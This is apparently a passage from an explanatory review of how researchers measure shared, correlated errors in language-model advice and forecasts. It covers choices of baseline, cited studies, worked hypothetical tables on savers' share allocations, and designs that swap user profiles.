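In the financial-advice simulation, savers in their twenties held far too little in shares by the life-cycle standard, while those in their fifties held about the right amount. Someone who expects independent errors could compare savers of the same age, perhaps find that their remaining errors look unrelated, and conclude that errors are independent after adjusting for age. A sceptic would reply that much of the young savers' error came from one rule about building up cash first, so adjusting for age removes the shared error in dispute. On the third view, this is a typical group error. All three would accept the same figures but disagree about how similar errors must be to count as evidence of a shared mistake.

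### The choice of baseline

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* examines this problem for different models that answer the same questions. The simplest baseline uses only each model's accuracy. If two models are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and their mistakes are independent, they should both be right or both be wrong on a proportion p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) of questions. Agreement above that proportion counts as excess.

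Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard. Two models each answer 90% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones correctly, and chance alone decides which ones.

| | Each model right | Both right | Both wrong | Same result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 90% | 81% | 1% | 82% |
| Hard questions | 30% | 9% | 49% | 58% |
| All questions | 60% | 45% | 25% | 70% |
| Baseline from accuracy alone | 60% | 36% | 16% | 52% |

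The models get the same result 18 percentage points more often than the baseline predicts, and their errors have a correlation of 0.375. But a baseline that accounts for difficulty predicts the same result 70% of the time, and the excess disappears.

Similarly, in real data from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, adding difficulty to the baseline greatly reduced the excess correlation between models and made some of it slightly negative. But analysts have to infer difficulty from the models' mistakes, so a question that every model gets wrong looks hard even if they all learned the same myth. When the researchers analysed only OpenAI's models, the excess correlation fell to the level of noise, because the difficulty estimates had already accounted for whatever those models had in common. It reappeared as they added other companies' models, which suggests that monoculture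 is hardest to measure when the models are most alike.

The researchers also prove that a baseline can explain any pattern of agreement if it includes enough hidden features of the questions. So analysts can't choose the baseline from the data alone. The researchers advise deciding on theoretical grounds which similarities the baseline may explain away, checking whether the result holds under other reasonable baselines, and looking for the reason if it doesn't. On one leaderboard, this last step showed that the models formed two clusters, which matched who had built them rather than which subjects they were good at. The researchers take this as evidence of some real monoculture.

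In a test of advice, users take the place of questions. If every model recommends that young savers put too little in stocks, a baseline that adjusts for how difficult each user is will classify young savers as hard cases, and the models' common error won't count as shared.

### What the measured correlations compare

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) simulated markets in which AI agents bet on which of two answers is true. In the main result, the errors of two agents that ran on the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, and faced the same question had a correlation of 0.70. By the formula for the effective number, ten such agents were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and forty were worth hardly more.

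The agents could see the market price, which is another shared influence on their answers. But agents that answered separately still had an average correlation of 0.68 when they shared a model and 0.40 when they didn't. None of these figures is adjusted for question difficulty, and the questions came from a test of common misconceptions, which may have raised the figures.

Two of the experiments are relevant to tailoring. Giving each agent a different role, such as sceptic or domain expert, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without a clear change in accuracy. Preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the preferred answer in each pair, raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in one model with 8 billion parameters.

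*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. On one leaderboard with 71 models, their wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

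This measure counts only questions that both models got wrong, so two models can't score highly just because both are accurate. But some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and a baseline of random picking doesn't account for this. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* found much less excess correlation on the same two leaderboards.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each error is the model's probability for an event minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 across the three pairs.

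This figure is less striking than it looks, because both errors are measured against the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters know nothing about events that happen half the time. Their guesses are unrelated and average around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each guess a variance of 0.04, so the correlation between their errors is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86. A better sign of a shared mistake in Spiro's data is that all three models overestimated how likely events were, by 7 to 14 points on average.

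Spiro also tested whether the models' errors had passed to human forecasters, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. Metaculus's combined human forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but they also moved towards the truth. After Spiro accounted for the movement towards the truth, a human forecast that started 10 points below the models' rose by only about an extra 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. The test had a 23% probability of detecting an effect of this size, so errors may still have spread. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they were presumably harder to mislead than people who ask a chatbot because they don't know the answer.

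None of these studies compares tailored advice across users. Ten agents with the same question and model resemble ten users who reveal nothing about themselves and for whom the same answer is right. With tailored advice, both what users reveal and the right answer, θᵢ, differ between users. The 0.70 also describes variation across questions, not across models, so we can't use it as an estimate of ρ. The studies suggest that a second chatbot is a weak check on the first. The experiment with roles also shows that most of a correlation can remain when instructions vary, although a role isn't information about anyone's circumstances.

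Studies closer to personal advice often have no right answer to compare replies with. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) reports that three leading models mainly offered reassurance in 91 to 99.8% of their replies to 1,280 personal situations from Reddit, compared with 46% of the human replies. The models' effective number of approaches was between 1.01 and 1.45, while people's was 3.87. The models' numbers are similar to the figure of 1.4 forecasters, but they measure how varied the replies were, and reassurance may often have been the best response.

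*BehaviorBench* (2026) scores predictions of real users' decisions. GPT-5.4 made many of the same mistakes whether it received a user's recent history, a summary profile or selected records. Because this comparison matches errors on the same user's decision, the overlap shows that some decisions are hard to predict. It doesn't show that one fault affects different users.

### A design with users and models

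Researchers could separate the three positions by giving several models the same users and questions twice, once without personal information and once with it. Zhong and colleagues ran both conditions when they tested value prediction. A test of advice would also need a standard to measure errors against, such as the life-cycle model that Choukhmane and colleagues used, or a record of later outcomes. The table shows hypothetical errors, in percentage points, in tailored advice about shares.

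| | Saver A, aged 25 | Saver B, aged 29 | Saver C, aged 61 | Saver D, aged 64 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | −10 | −14 | −13 | −11 | −12 |
| Model 2 | −13 | −11 | +14 | +10 | 0 |
| Model 3 | −7 | +7 | +5 | −5 | 0 |
| Average | −10 | −6 | +2 | −2 | −4 |

Model 1 is too cautious with everyone. Model 2 is too cautious with the young and too bold with the old, and Model 3's errors have no obvious pattern. A researcher who tested only one of these models might therefore adopt any of the three positions, depending on which model they tested.

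With all three models, she can split each error into parts. The next table shows the parts of the −13 error that Saver A gets from Model 2. The last column gives each part's share of the total variation around −4, calculated by summing the squares of that part over all twelve errors.

| Part of the error | Saver A with Model 2 | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all models and savers | −4 | |
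| Model: Model 2's average compared with that overall average | +4 | 34% |
| Group: young savers compared with all savers | −4 | 17% |
| Model and group: Model 2's particular treatment of the young | −8 | 34% |
| User: Saver A compared with other young savers | −2 | 4% |
| Residual | +1 | 11% |

The shared error c for users of one model is the overall average plus the model part. It is −12 for Model 1 and 0 for the others. Differences in c between models create the error correlation ρ.

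The user part shows that a saver is a hard case for every model, or that the researcher has misjudged what is best for her. The residual combines one model's misreading of one person with random variation between answers. As *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) notes for a similar design, one answer per combination can't separate the two, so researchers should ask each question several times.

Each position predicts a different change when the models receive personal information. If tailoring makes errors independent, the overall average and the model and group parts should all shrink towards zero. If errors stay systematic, the overall average and the model part should remain while the user part shrinks. If tailoring regroups errors, the model part should shrink while the part for model and group grows. The runs with and without personal information use the same users and questions, so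 harder questions can't explain a change between them.

The researchers still have to choose the groups before they see the errors. If they put each saver in a separate group, the group parts would absorb the user part and the residual, and the third view would be true by definition.

Some of this analysis doesn't require knowing the best advice, θᵢ. As in the comparison of prompts by men and women, θᵢ cancels out when one recommendation is subtracted from another for the same saver, so the recommendations alone are enough to measure how far the models' average errors differ. But telling whether Model 1's advice is too cautious or the other two models' advice is too bold requires θᵢ.

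*Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026) makes this kind of comparison without a right answer to check against. Models from seven companies scored 1,946 transcripts of calls between company managers and analysts on 13 measures, such as how positive the managers sounded. On average, 34% of the variation in scores came from differences between transcripts that the models agreed on, 33% came from some models scoring higher than others across all transcripts, and 32% came from models differing in how they scored particular transcripts. If advice behaves similarly, the part due to the model could be large.

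*Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) is probably the closest precedent for the full design, and it measures errors against real outcomes. Sixteen models rated mathematics lessons from transcripts, and the researchers compared the ratings with how much the teachers' pupils had learned. The choice of model accounted for only about 7% of the variation in squared error, and the choice of prompt for about 2%. But squared error doesn't show whether a rating was too high or too low. When Hardy and Kim kept the sign, more of the variation depended on the lesson and the aspect of teaching being rated, which suggests that different models often erred in the same direction. Ratings on which three models agreed were no better at predicting what pupils learned, and often worse.

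That study had no users or profiles. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026) did test four AI advisers with the same seven simulated help-seekers, but it scored the advisers on how supportive they were, not on whether their advice was right.

### Swapping profiles while the question stays fixed

An easier test changes one part of a user's profile, keeps the question and evidence the same, and compares the answers. *The Analyst in the Prompt* (Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) used this approach with twelve models and 3,575 financial reports by American companies. Each model gave two scores between −1 and +1. One was a neutral reading of the evidence, which shouldn't depend on who is asking, and the other could adapt to the user.

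Telling the models to act as a particular kind of investor, such as a short seller (who profits when prices fall), moved the supposedly neutral score by 0.20 on average across the four main roles. At first, the role also affected which passages the model read. When the models read the same passages regardless of role, 69% of the effect remained, so most of it came from how they interpreted the evidence. The effect was usually smaller, but still present, when the prompt described the outlook as the user's instead of the model's own.

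Researchers could test the visa advice in the same way by asking for the processing time separately from the date to apply. Only the date should differ between the nurse and the student. If the processing time also differs, the profile is affecting the model's answer to a factual question. Researchers could also change the user's stated opinion, which can expose sycophantic errors that are uncorrelated across users.

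But if the model gives both users the same processing time, and that time is three months too short, the swap won't reveal the error. A constant error cancels when you compare two answers, as Asaad and colleagues point out about their own measure. They also stress that a score can change without becoming wrong. A swap test therefore shows how a model reacts to a profile, but it can't measure c.

Repeated runs are necessary here too, because answers vary even when the profile stays the same. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) changed only the gender, role or education of simulated survey respondents, and used repeated runs with the profile unchanged to estimate how large an effect chance would produce. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, rewriting a complaint in the style of different personas had a consistent effect, but it explained only 1.6% of the variation in one system's scores for the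 same complaint. The order of the answer options and random variation together explained 12.4%. A researcher who ran each version once could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the persona.

### Why one model is not enough

A study of one model can estimate the model's average error precisely if it has thousands of users and a good standard. But it contains only one value of c, so it can't show how much c varies between models. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes the general point that when the model is fixed, its effect is a constant and drops out of the variance.

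Testing more users doesn't solve this. The average errors of the three invented models (−12, 0 and 0) have a standard deviation of about 7 points. If such averages follow a bell curve and the three models are a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 4 to 44 points. If 30 models gave the same estimate, the interval would run from about 5.5 to 9 points. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models, so it describes its estimates of the variation between models as only indicative.

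Whether errors appear shared depends on which population of models is considered, and real models aren't a random sample. *Monoculture Robust Learning* distinguishes errors that come from the training data from errors that come from chance events during training. If the data include nobody from a small group, every model trained on that data may fail the group, even if the developer repeats the training many times with new random seeds. The error would vary little across those runs, although better data could remove it.

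### Why long-run interests are hard to score

All these designs except the swap test need a good estimate of θᵢ to measure error. A standard that leaves out sleepless nights can shift the overall average but not the differences between models, so those differences are more trustworthy when the standard is in doubt.

Measures that are quick to collect can mislead about people's long-run interests. In Hardy and Kim's study, the models that best matched expert ratings were not correspondingly better at identifying the lessons of teachers whose pupils learned more, and were often worse. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that an AI that tried to build a relationship with people lifted their mood by about 2.5 percentage points compared with one that avoided doing so. The benefit faded over repeated sessions, and people's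 longer-term well-being didn't improve. Judging the AIs by mood after each conversation would have favoured the one that tried to build a relationship.

*Safe for Whom?* (2025) argues that judges must also consider each user's circumstances and vulnerabilities, because the same advice can pose different risks to different people. In interviews for *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), users of a personalized research assistant identified nine common kinds of error that automated tests hadn't caught. In one kind, the system took something true of a few of a researcher's papers and applied it to all her work.

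Even a recorded outcome doesn't reveal θᵢ. If a saver holds 45% in shares and retires comfortably, researchers can use past returns to calculate what 60% would have earned her, but not whether she would have sold in a panic after a crash. For a career change or a divorce, they can't calculate the alternative at all. They could randomly assign different advice to similar people and compare how the groups do. This could give a fair estimate of shared and group errors, because those are averages, but it wouldn't show what was best for each person. A trial of pension advice would also take decades, and the developer would have replaced the model long before it ended.
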